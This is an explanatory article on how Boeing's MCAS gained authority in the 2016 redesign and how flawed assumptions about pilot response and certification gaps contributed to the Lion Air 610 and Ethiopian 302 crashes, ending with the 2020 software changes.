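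The panel found no studies supporting the FAA's times. The three-second figure comes from decades-old guidance, such as a 1968 circular, written when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA studies found that general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small private aircraft, could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than those in the guidance, even for events the pilots expected.

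A fixed delay is still useful in a flight test, because it lets engineers compare results and stops test pilots from reacting unrealistically fast. It becomes a problem when it is used in place of evidence of how quickly airline crews react. The FAA required manufacturers to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so a company could use one second for a subtle fault without explaining why. A crew might need far longer than that to notice a trim wheel moving while several alarms are going off.

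Boeing's hazard assessment also relied on four assumptions about what crews would do. One, taken from the FAA's flight-test guidance, was that a pilot who feels a heavy control column will immediately re-trim or change the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions. This assumption matters most when the system repeats a command, because the effects add up unless the pilot fully corrects the trim each time.

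Assumptions like these affect the severity class because engineers rank a failure by its effect after the crew has responded. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, a manufacturer could count the crew's corrective action in its assessment if the crew had time to take it, could do so without endangering their other safety tasks, and needed no exceptional skill or strength. A runaway that would crash the aircraft if nobody touched the controls might then be classed only as major, because the remaining effects are a few seconds of heavy forces on the control column and some extra work. The lower class has an easier safety target and requires less demanding checks.

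The FAA gives a crew action either full credit or none, because it does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. An action that passes the test therefore counts as if every crew will perform it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and one crew in a hundred responds too late to prevent a crash. Crashes would then occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. The safety assessment would still list the fault only as a major failure that met the target for major failures.

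Removing the credit for pilots' responses altogether would not work either, because pilots handle many failures reliably and no aircraft can correct every fault by itself. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers can still take this credit, but they should support it better by verifying that the crew will get the expected indication, recognise it and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and should not use crew action in place of sound design.

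### When a larger limit makes the same sensor unacceptable

The invented trim function from the previous section moves the stabilizer at 0.3 degrees per second, and the pilot can hold the nose level against 1.5 degrees of mistrim. Suppose the function relies on one sensor, which gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and each false reading triggers one command.

With a limit of 1 degree, the pilot still has a third of the holding capacity left, and the engineers class the failure as major. If the limit is 2.5 degrees and the pilot responds in four seconds, the mistrim reaches 1.2 degrees and only a fifth of the capacity remains, so they class the failure as hazardous. If the pilot takes ten seconds, the mistrim reaches the full 2.5 degrees, which is more than the elevator can hold, and the failure is catastrophic.

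| Size limit | Pilot responds after | Mistrim | Class | Is one sensor acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 4 or 10 seconds | 1.0 degree | Major | Yes, it just meets the 1-in-100,000 target |
| 2.5 degrees | 4 seconds | 1.2 degrees | Hazardous | No, it fails 100 times too often |
| 2.5 degrees | 10 seconds | 2.5 degrees | Catastrophic | No, whatever its failure rate |

The sensor is equally reliable in every row. Giving more authority to the system that acts on its readings made each false reading more harmful, so the design now misses a target that did not apply before. A sensor a hundred times more reliable could in principle solve the problem in the middle row, but no single sensor is good enough for the last row.

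The usual remedy is a second sensor, with the function switching itself off when the two disagree. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both give false readings during a two-hour flight is

(2 × 1/100,000)² = 4 in 10 billion,

or 2 in 10 billion per flight hour, which is within the catastrophic target. The function will now shut down whenever either sensor fails, about once in 50,000 hours. That is acceptable if losing it is only a minor failure.

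Multiplying the sensors' failure probabilities is valid only if the sensors fail independently. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one workshop could miscalibrate both sensors in the same way, the second sensor gives much less protection than the calculation implies.

A manufacturer can also get closer to the target without changing the hardware, by counting a failure only in the flight conditions where it is severe. In its assessment of MCAS, Boeing combined the probability of a system failure with a 1-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. The result met the hazardous target. The same factor would take the invented sensor from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the probability allowed by the target it had missed.

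The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice. In its view, the factor was meant for choosing the conditions in which to test an aircraft's handling, not for calculating whether a system was reliable enough. Multiplying by the factor could be reasonable if the failure did less harm in ordinary flight. But a false angle-of-attack reading can trigger MCAS in ordinary flight too, so the manufacturer would also have to rank the severity of the failure there and meet the matching reliability target without the factor.

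Such factors can be very uncertain. The FAA's 2024 guidance lists the chance that a flight will reach a condition requiring a stall warning as 1 in 100 from in-service observation and as 4 in a million from a Dutch study. The first figure is 2,500 times the second, and an error that large would exceed the gap between the major and hazardous targets.

The certification procedure for modified aircraft makes it easy to overlook an unchanged sensor. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that amends an approved design must reassess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensing system fell into neither group, because it was kept from the 737 NG and MCAS did not alter how it worked. But MCAS relied on its readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover areas "affecting a change", so that reviewers would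 examine what a new function depends on, even if it is unchanged.

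## How did MCAS's authority grow during development?

Boeing first used MCAS on a military tanker, then adapted it for the 737 MAX to use in fast, hard turns. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to slow flight near a stall.

The tanker, a version of the 767 airliner, had an MCAS that compared two angle-of-attack sensors, so one false reading could not set it off. It acted only once and had limited power to move the nose, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the column. The MAX entered service with none of these protections, a contrast the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew in its report.

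Boeing nevertheless treated the 767 tanker as a precedent. In a presentation to the FAA after the Lion Air crash, it said that one of its failure analyses had not examined MCAS as a new feature of the MAX because the tanker already had it. The U.S. House of Representatives (2020) printed this presentation in the record of its 30 October 2019 hearing, along with two versions of the "coordination sheet" containing Boeing's internal requirements for MCAS. The sheets give the figures and list the changes in each revision from A to G.

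### A function for fast turns

In wind-tunnel tests, the engines pushed the nose up at medium Mach numbers (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). Boeing's pilots tried MCAS in a motion simulator, including in two sessions in October and November 2012. MCAS made the column heavier in turns, as intended, but the nose still tended to rise by itself once the aircraft began to buffet (shake as air separates from the wing).

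The engineers had chosen a stabilizer speed that would correct the column force up to that point, and they knew it would correct less of the force beyond that. They then tested an aerodynamic change in the wind tunnel and found that it reduced the pitch-up. With both that change and MCAS, the simulated aircraft behaved well enough. In revisions A to C, the engineers adjusted the requirements based on simulator sessions and predictions of how the aircraft would fly.

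At this stage MCAS worked only at high speed, from about Mach 0.68 to 0.82, and only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high. It could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. G-force, which engineers call load factor, is 1 g in steady level flight and rises when the aircraft turns or pulls up. The g-force threshold in the old requirements appears to have been 1.3 g.

Few airline passengers ever feel 1.3 g for long. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 25-degree bank produces 1.10 g, a 30-degree bank produces 1.15 g, and a bank of about 40 degrees produces 1.3 g.

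### The redesign of 30 March 2016

Boeing approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, the date on Revision D, after flight tests showed a problem in low-speed stalls with the flaps retracted. Revision D gives the aim as better stall "characteristics and identification", but does not describe what the test pilots felt. Under the rules it cites, the aircraft must give the pilot a clear and distinctive sign that it has stalled. Its nose must not pitch up abnormally, and the pilot must need to keep pulling on the column all the way into the stall.

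Based on the flight tests, the pilots rated the loss of MCAS in low-speed stalls as a major failure, so they evidently thought the aircraft needed help in those stalls. Moving the stabilizer nose-down as the stall approached would make them pull harder on the column and help the nose drop.

Boeing therefore gave MCAS a second function. It also updated the system's commands for high-speed flight, where tests had shown that the aircraft's handling in manoeuvres needed some improvement.

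| | Before March 2016 | Revision D |
|---|---|---|
| Speed range | About Mach 0.68 to 0.82 | Mach 0.20 to 0.84 |
| G-force needed | Above about 1.3 g | None |
| Largest command at high speed | 0.6 degrees | 0.65 degrees |
| Largest command at low speed | MCAS did not operate | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to complete the largest command | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

MCAS's authority grew almost entirely at low speed, while its largest command at high speed hardly changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later described this growth as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

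Boeing continued to revise MCAS after Revision D. Revision E, which Boeing checked in the simulator in June 2016, raised some of the angles at which MCAS would start, to leave more margin before it acted. Revisions F and G, in 2017 and 2018, adjusted the start angles and commands for two other models, the 737-7 and 737-10. None of these revisions changed the maximum of 2.5 degrees.

### Why slow flight needed a bigger movement

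The force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the speed. At half the speed, each degree of stabilizer movement produces about a quarter of the force, so the stabilizer has to move about four times as far to produce the same force. Four times 0.65 degrees is 2.6 degrees, close to the figure Boeing chose. This estimate is rough because the engines' effect on the nose also varies with speed. Boeing set the actual figures by calculating how much stabilizer movement would spare the pilot from having to push the column forward.

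On this reasoning, 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement in slow flight is no more violent than 0.65 degrees in fast flight. That holds if the aircraft is flying slowly, but MCAS chose the size of its command from the angle of attack and the Mach number, and air forces can be strong even at a low Mach number because air is much denser near the ground. In a standard atmosphere, an aircraft at Mach 0.5 and 5,000 feet meets nearly 40 percent more air pressure from its own motion than one at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, so each degree of stabilizer movement pushes harder.

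This combination hardly matters when the sensor works, because an aircraft flying level at Mach 0.5 near the ground has a small angle of attack and MCAS stays off. If the reading is falsely high, MCAS responds as if the aircraft were stalling and commands a stabilizer movement sized for slow flight, which has a much larger effect at high speed. The stabilizer also stays where MCAS has put it as the aircraft dives and gains speed.

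### What the g-force condition had been doing

Boeing could not keep the g-force condition unchanged when it extended MCAS to stalls. A pilot who slows an aircraft gradually with the wings level reaches the stall at about 1 g, so a 1.3 g threshold would have kept MCAS off where Boeing now wanted it to act.

The g-force condition had also protected against a broken angle-of-attack sensor, whether or not anyone intended this. An accelerometer measures g-force without using the angle-of-attack vane on the aircraft's nose. While MCAS needed both measurements to be high, a vane stuck at a false value could not activate it until the aircraft made a hard turn or pull-up at high speed. Once Boeing removed the condition, a single false angle-of-attack reading could activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

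The version of MCAS that existed before March 2016 would almost certainly have stayed off when the flaps came up on Lion Air flight 610. Early in the flight, the plane's two airspeed displays read 306 and 318 knots, roughly half the speed of sound at that height and well below that version's minimum of Mach 0.68. The steepest bank that set off a warning was 35 degrees, which gives 1.22 g in a level turn.

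Boeing could have used a second vane to replace the lost check, since the MAX had one on each side of its nose. But each of the two flight control computers used only the vane on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on each flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, the left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. A faulty vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

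### What one command could do, and then another

Boeing chose MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second based on data analysis and simulator trials. Some press reports state that the original version moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees "in 10 seconds", which would be 0.06 degrees per second, less than a quarter of the rate in Boeing's papers. Revision D does not list a change of rate. The reports may have combined the original 0.6 degrees with the duration of the new maximum movement, which took 9.3 seconds.

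Because the pilots' electric trim was slower than MCAS, undoing a full command meant holding the thumb switch for

2.5 ÷ 0.2 = 12.5 seconds.

The coordination sheets specify that, after the five-second wait following the pilot's trim input, MCAS would resume with the new, manually trimmed stabilizer position "as the reference position". It did not store the stabilizer's position from before the first command.

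According to KNKT, Boeing based this on the assumption that a pilot who used the switches would keep trimming until the aircraft was fully back in balance. The new position would then be correct, and a fresh start would do no harm.

MCAS moved the stabilizer back only when the angle-of-attack reading fell half a degree below the level that had triggered MCAS, so a sensor stuck at a high value also prevented that movement.

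A steady false reading produced only one command if the pilots left the trim switches alone. A short press made matters worse than no press at all, because it reset MCAS without taking out much of the mistrim. Suppose a pilot pressed the switch for an instant after the first full command. The second would finish about 24 seconds after the first began:

9.3 + 5 + 9.3 = 23.6 seconds.

Two uncorrected MCAS commands would together call for 5 degrees of stabilizer movement. KNKT gives the stabilizer's whole range as 17.1 degrees, but most of that raises the nose. From the position where the stabilizer lines up with the fuselage, it can travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two commands from there would move it to its limit before the second was complete. With the old maximum of 0.6 degrees per command, the same two commands would have used 1.2 of the 4.2 degrees.

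### Lion Air flight 610

The cockpit trim indicator shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree. Zero is fully nose-down, so the reading is also the number of degrees of nose-down travel left.

On flight 610, the stabilizer was at 6.1 units when the flaps finished retracting, about two minutes after takeoff. Automatic trim, evidently MCAS, then ran for about 10 seconds and moved it to 3.8. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up for five seconds, which brought the stabilizer back to 4.7.

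Extending the flaps also switched MCAS off, because it worked only when they were retracted. Nothing in KNKT's account suggests that the crew knew this. Short automatic trim movements continued, presumably from the older speed trim function, but MCAS did nothing for more than two and a half minutes. Then the flaps came up again, and the cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of it. MCAS activated as soon as they were fully retracted, at 06:25:27 local time.

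Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times while the captain was flying. He interrupted it each time with the thumb switch, usually within three to seven seconds, so no command finished. After most of his corrections, the trim indicator stood between 5 and 6 units.

Adding up the times in KNKT's log gives about 96 seconds of MCAS movement, or roughly

96 × 0.27 ≈ 26 degrees.

Together, the 21 commands added up to one and a half times the stabilizer's entire range, although each was within the 2.5-degree limit. The captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet only by trimming nose-up for a total of about two minutes over the same period, which at 0.2 degrees per second reversed some 24 degrees. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering air traffic control.

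At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated, 12 seconds later.

| Local time | MCAS moves nose-down for | First officer then trims nose-up for | Recorded position | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units, then 3.5 | Not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 more | 2.9 units, then 3.4 | 65 pounds |
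| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |
| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None recorded | Not given | Not given |

In the first four rounds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. The stabilizer moved just over 5 degrees and ended 0.3 degrees short of its limit. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The recording stopped about eight seconds after the first officer's last trim input.

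The first officer was pulling with 93 pounds of force, and the nose was still going down. That is nearly twice the 50 pounds that FAA flight-test guidance, cited in Boeing's coordination sheets, treats as an acceptable minimum for pulling an aircraft to the greatest load its structure is designed to carry in service.

All four MCAS commands in that last minute lasted longer than 2.2 seconds, so under the old limit each would have stopped at 0.6 degrees, for a total of 2.4. Ten seconds of pilot trim moves the stabilizer about 2 degrees, so by this rough calculation the same brief inputs that fell so far short would have nearly cancelled MCAS out and kept the aircraft close to balance. Under the new limit, corrections had to be long and exact. The crew might have behaved differently with a milder fault, and 21 smaller commands would still have been a serious distraction.

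### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The false reading on flight 302 had a different cause. The NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The agency complained that Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence the NTSB had supplied for this finding.

MCAS reacted in the same way. BEA records that once the flaps were fully retracted, it ran for nine seconds, nearly a full command, and left the stabilizer at 2.1 units. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moved about 2.4 degrees, so it must have started near 4.5. The stabilizer now had less nose-down travel left than another full command would use. After just one activation, the pilot flying pulled on the column with more than 90 pounds of force, about as much as the Lion Air first officer did at the very end.

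He then trimmed nose-up. MCAS activated a second time at 05:40:22 UTC, five seconds after he stopped, and a "Don't sink" ground proximity warning sounded. The crew trimmed nose-up again and moved the cutout switches, as instructed in the procedure issued after the Lion Air crash.

The switches stopped MCAS but left the aircraft with a large nose-down mistrim, which the crew could not correct with the hand wheel at that speed. Later the electric trim was working again, and the crew made two brief nose-up inputs with the thumb switches. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for the last time. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) puts the crash at 05:44 UTC, less than four minutes after the second MCAS activation, 28 nautical miles south-east of Addis Ababa airport.

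## Why did no full safety review follow?

Boeing's last documented safety analysis of MCAS covered Revision C, the high-speed version with the 0.6-degree limit, but the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The March 2016 redesign therefore entered service based on analysis of a much weaker function.

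Boeing also left its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment unchanged. Neither described the extension of MCAS to slow flight or the stall rules that it now helped the aircraft meet. Boeing's hazard assessment still rated the loss of MCAS as minor, although the company's own pilots had rated it as major in low-speed stalls.

### The case for leaving the analysis alone

Boeing judged that fast flight was the critical case for MCAS, so it concluded that adding commands for slow flight did not require revising the analysis. The FAA later gave the same explanation, saying that the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight.

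An analysis of fast flight also covers slow flight if a function commands the same stabilizer movement at every speed. Boeing had identified fast flight as the critical case before it redesigned MCAS, and the new design did not meet that condition. It commanded much larger movements at low Mach numbers and no longer needed a high g-force to activate.

Another Boeing study, the single and multiple failure analysis, might have caught the problem because it traced how failures in one system affect the rest of the aircraft. For angle of attack, Boeing examined only the combination it considered worst, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

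That reasoning leaves out how often each failure happens. Two sensors rarely fail together, but MCAS changed what happens when one sensor fails. With the invented failure rate used earlier, a false reading from the one sensor MCAS was using would be 50,000 times as common as both sensors failing on the same flight.

European reviewers had recommended that Boeing submit this analysis for certification, but Boeing kept it internal. The panel concluded that looking only at the worst case had hidden the danger of a single false reading.

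The panel could not identify an independent safety group at Boeing whose job was to challenge such decisions. Each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed, and the hazard assessments seemed to record finished designs rather than shape them. Boeing relied heavily on its test pilots to judge how the systems worked together, but they could judge only what they had been told. Even the 737 MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

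### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing treated a correct response by the crew as adequate protection against an erroneous activation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this departed from the company's own instructions for safe design, under which engineers should try to remove a hazard, or add protective features and warnings, before relying on pilots.

The assumption that a pilot would respond within four seconds made the larger limit look harmless. Boeing counted only the first 1.08 of the 2.5 degrees that a full command would move the stabilizer.

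Boeing also concluded that several erroneous activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose each activation adds *d* degrees of mistrim, and the pilot then removes a fraction *f* of all the mistrim that has built up. Over many rounds, the peak mistrim approaches

*d* ÷ *f*.

If the pilot removes all of it every time, as Boeing assumed, *f* is 1 and the peak never exceeds *d*. With *d* at 1.08 degrees, the peaks approach 2.2 degrees if the pilot removes half each time, and 4.3 degrees if the pilot removes a quarter. The latter is slightly more than the 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel available when the stabilizer starts in line with the fuselage. If the pilot responds more slowly, *d* is also larger in every round.

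Boeing had evidence that a response could take much longer than four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator. The pilot found the result catastrophic because of an "inability to arrest the airplane overspeed", according to Boeing's hazard assessment. The House committee reports that Boeing never shared this result with the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots.

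One slow response is weak evidence of how quickly a typical crew would react, and MCAS was much less powerful in 2012. But the hazard assessment describes the failure as MCAS operating "to pilot reaction", which suggests that the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot intervened. At 0.27 degrees per second, it would move 2.7 degrees in ten seconds. If the simulator reproduced that movement, the original MCAS could have caused it only if its 0.6-degree limit had also failed. After March 2016, one false reading was enough to make MCAS command 2.5 degrees. The redesign gave Boeing a strong reason to re-examine the 2012 result.

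The analysis also left out many of the other problems a crew would face at the same time. On the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, these included a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing reused assumptions from earlier programmes about how crews handle a false angle-of-attack reading, and did not fully assess the crew's workload with MCAS added. It also did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule on equipment that crews use, so nobody designed human-factors tests for it.

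In September 2019 the NTSB similarly criticized Boeing for testing how pilots responded to unwanted stabilizer movement without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause it. The pilots in those tests never had to notice the moving trim wheel amid the other alerts that a false reading would set off. The tests therefore could not show whether Boeing's assumption about pilot responses held when a sensor failed.

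Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the 737 NG. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and that some new pilots, including the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, went straight to the MAX.

The crews' share of responsibility is still disputed. US and French investigators commented that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the performance of flight 302's crew. Hart (2019), who chaired the joint review, noted in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* that some pilots knew how to handle the failure and some did not, even after the first crash had drawn attention to it. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, who recognised what was happening and told them what to do.

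Boeing assumed in its analysis that crews would respond correctly. Better crew performance might have saved either flight, but that doesn't justify the assumption. If some trained crews can handle a failure and others can't, the design needs protection that doesn't depend on which crew is flying.

### The questions Boeing's engineers asked

In December 2015, three months before the redesign, Boeing engineers raised concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, eleven weeks after it, they asked how false readings would affect MCAS and whether a pilot could counteract repeated activations. The House committee found that Boeing did not investigate these concerns thoroughly enough and that the engineers' colleagues dismissed some of them.

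One of the people who raised concerns was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf. Neither that person nor Boeing told the FAA about the concerns, and no regulation specifically required them to.

These messages show that Boeing's engineers had thought of both parts of the accident scenario, a false reading and repeated activation, about nine months before certification. They don't prove that Boeing knew MCAS was dangerous, because large aircraft programmes produce a great many technical questions, and investigators picked these out after two crashes had shown which ones mattered. A reopened hazard assessment would have required Boeing to rank both the false reading and the repeated activation and record its reasons.

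Whistleblowers complained more broadly to the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had not listened to specialist engineers during the certification of the 737 MAX. This is consistent with what happened to the MCAS questions, but the messages are stronger evidence because they date from before the crashes.

### What Boeing told the FAA

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed whether to stop using the name MCAS. The company's tracking database listed the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The cost would come from changing manuals and training. The group decided to keep the name inside Boeing and describe the function externally as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

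Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to move to the MAX with no more than 16 hours of Level B training, which they could complete through lectures or on a computer, without a flight simulator. Earlier the same month, Teal had listed threats to that goal, including an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary.

Boeing denies concealing anything. In a September 2020 letter to the House committee, it said its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, by name and as a "new" system. It also pointed out that the 2013 group had kept the name. MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, so describing it that way was not false. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators.

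But a reviewer could know that MCAS existed without knowing how far it could move the stabilizer. MCAS took up two lines of a 482-slide presentation in May 2012, Insurance Journal (2020) reported, citing a timeline compiled by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the FAA. Boeing had indicated early on that MCAS would seldom activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it sent the agency no certification documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing's statement about disclosure and the inspector general's finding can both be true.

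The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, Courthouse News reported. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments. Many of the certification documents were revisions of 737 NG documents, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole function from the safety assessment alone.

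The lack of a full safety review affected pilot training. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's senior managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. Boeing said that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed. That description applied to MCAS with a working sensor, but a false reading could activate the redesigned system soon after takeoff, as the flaps came up.

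Two months earlier, on 26 January 2016, the FAA had dropped another line of questioning. Its staff had worried that the many differences between the NG and the MAX might together call for more training than Boeing planned. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require it, and the FAA accepted this. The exchange was about training rather than the stabilizer, but like the MCAS analysis, it left unassessed how changes that look minor one at a time can matter in combination.

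After the timeline appeared, the FAA responded that its process depended on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". The Transportation Department blamed "a lack of effective communication" between the FAA and Boeing, NDTV reported. Boeing did not document the larger limit, which supports both replies. But neither reply explains why the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change while its certification engineers did not.

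### How much did delegation matter?

Under delegation, the FAA lets authorised employees of a manufacturer approve compliance on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, the documents that set out how Boeing would show compliance. By 2016 the delegated share had reached 87 percent and included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated those too.

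Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom only 24 were engineers. They had to check the work the FAA had not delegated and also audit Boeing. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff from the office, and some of them were new to the job. The panel thought these shortages might have left too few FAA specialists working on the MAX.

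The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. Those with a question had to try to settle it inside the company before taking it to FAA experts. In 2021 the Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. With MCAS, an authorised representative had agreed to the 2013 plan, and concerns known to an authorised representative never reached the FAA.

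The Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), which the Transportation Department set up after the crashes, supported keeping delegation. Hart told the Senate that some form of delegation would probably become more necessary, because regulators struggle to hire leading experts in fast-moving technologies. His panel took no position on delegation in general, but said that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. For MCAS, the panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

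That is plausible, but FAA involvement did not guarantee that specialists would prevail. In another dispute over the MAX, FAA specialists closely examined whether the design left the rudder cable vulnerable to fragments from a broken engine. At least 18 agency officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected to accepting the design, but FAA managers overruled them and found the aircraft compliant. An FAA engineer reviewing MCAS would also have started with documents that still described the old version.

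The inspector general nevertheless found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Two senior Republicans on the House committee expressed a similar view in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, adding that the FAA and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed only that both had followed the rules for certifying the MAX as a changed version of the 737 and for deciding which regulations applied. It found numerous instances in which Boeing's development process fell short of the industry standard the company had chosen to meet.

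The two findings are compatible because the FAA could accept a process as compliant without seeing all its weaknesses. The inspector general blamed FAA guidance that did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models, and reported that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the assessment Boeing submitted also left out its assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, so an FAA reviewer reading it could not have questioned the four-second assumption.

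### Which causes were enough on their own?

Boeing judged that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no reason to revise the safety assessment. That judgement was enough to prevent a new analysis, however well the FAA was staffed.

A new analysis might not have stopped the redesign. If Boeing's engineers had repeated the analysis with the same assumptions about pilots, they would have calculated a mistrim of 1.08 degrees, expected the crew to remove all of it, and ruled out any build-up from repeated commands, so the 2.5-degree limit could have passed. To find the danger, they would have needed to question those assumptions as well as update the figures, ideally by testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the alerts it triggers.

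The Speed Trim label, the scattered documents and the extent of delegation made it less likely that anyone outside the design team would notice the mistake in MCAS's design. They could not have made MCAS dangerous by themselves. Even with poor paperwork, it would have been much safer if Boeing had limited how far it could move the stabilizer in total, or required two sensors to agree. Delegation probably did the most harm of the three, because it took the MCAS safety documents away from the people best placed to ask for better ones.

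## What limits does the redesigned MCAS have?

Boeing's 2020 software gave MCAS the two protections that the 2016 version lacked, a second sensor and a limit on total movement. The largest single command stayed at 2.5 degrees. The rate of movement and the angles of attack at which MCAS starts also stayed the same, because the control column still had to feel heavier to meet the handling rules. The table is based on the FAA's 2020 summary.

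| Part of control authority | Original software | 2020 software |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one command | Up to 2.5 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees |
| Rate | 0.27 degrees per second | 0.27 degrees per second |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after each pilot trim input | Once per high angle-of-attack event |
| Cumulative effect | No limit | 2.5 degrees per event, and a separate limit across events |
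| Conditions for acting | One vane reads high | Two vanes agree within 5.5 degrees, and the angle rises past the threshold after the flaps retract |
| Effect of pulling the column | Does not stop MCAS | Does not stop MCAS |

### Comparing the two vanes

Each flight control computer now receives the readings from both vanes, and a monitor compares them once the flaps are up. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers switch off MCAS and the older speed trim function for the rest of the flight. A SPEED TRIM FAIL light then comes on.

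Two working vanes on opposite sides of the nose rarely agree exactly, because each has its own mechanical and electrical tolerances and the airflow on the two sides can differ briefly. Boeing chose a threshold of 5.5 degrees to allow for these differences. A much lower threshold would switch MCAS off when nothing was wrong, and a much higher one would let MCAS act on more false readings.

The computers still have to turn two slightly different readings into one angle. They take the middle value of the two current readings and the angle they selected last time. If the last selected angle was 3 degrees and the vanes now read 4 and 6, MCAS uses 4 degrees.

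If the left vane stays at 4 while a fault makes the right vane swing between 2 and 6, an average would swing between 3 and 5. Averaging was the weak point on Qantas Flight 72. The middle value stays at 4, because it can move only when both readings are above it or both are below it. One faulty vane therefore can't move the selected angle by itself.

Middle-value selection works less well for a steady error too small for the monitor to catch. If one vane always reads 5 degrees too high, the selected angle follows the healthy vane as the nose comes up, so MCAS starts at the right moment. As the angle falls, the selected angle follows the faulty vane, so MCAS holds its nose-down command longer than it should.

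### One command per event

A high angle-of-attack event begins when the selected angle rises past the MCAS threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, and ends when the angle falls far enough below the threshold. MCAS can activate only once per event. A vane that is already stuck high when the flaps retract cannot start an event. On both accident flights, the false reading was present before the flaps retracted.

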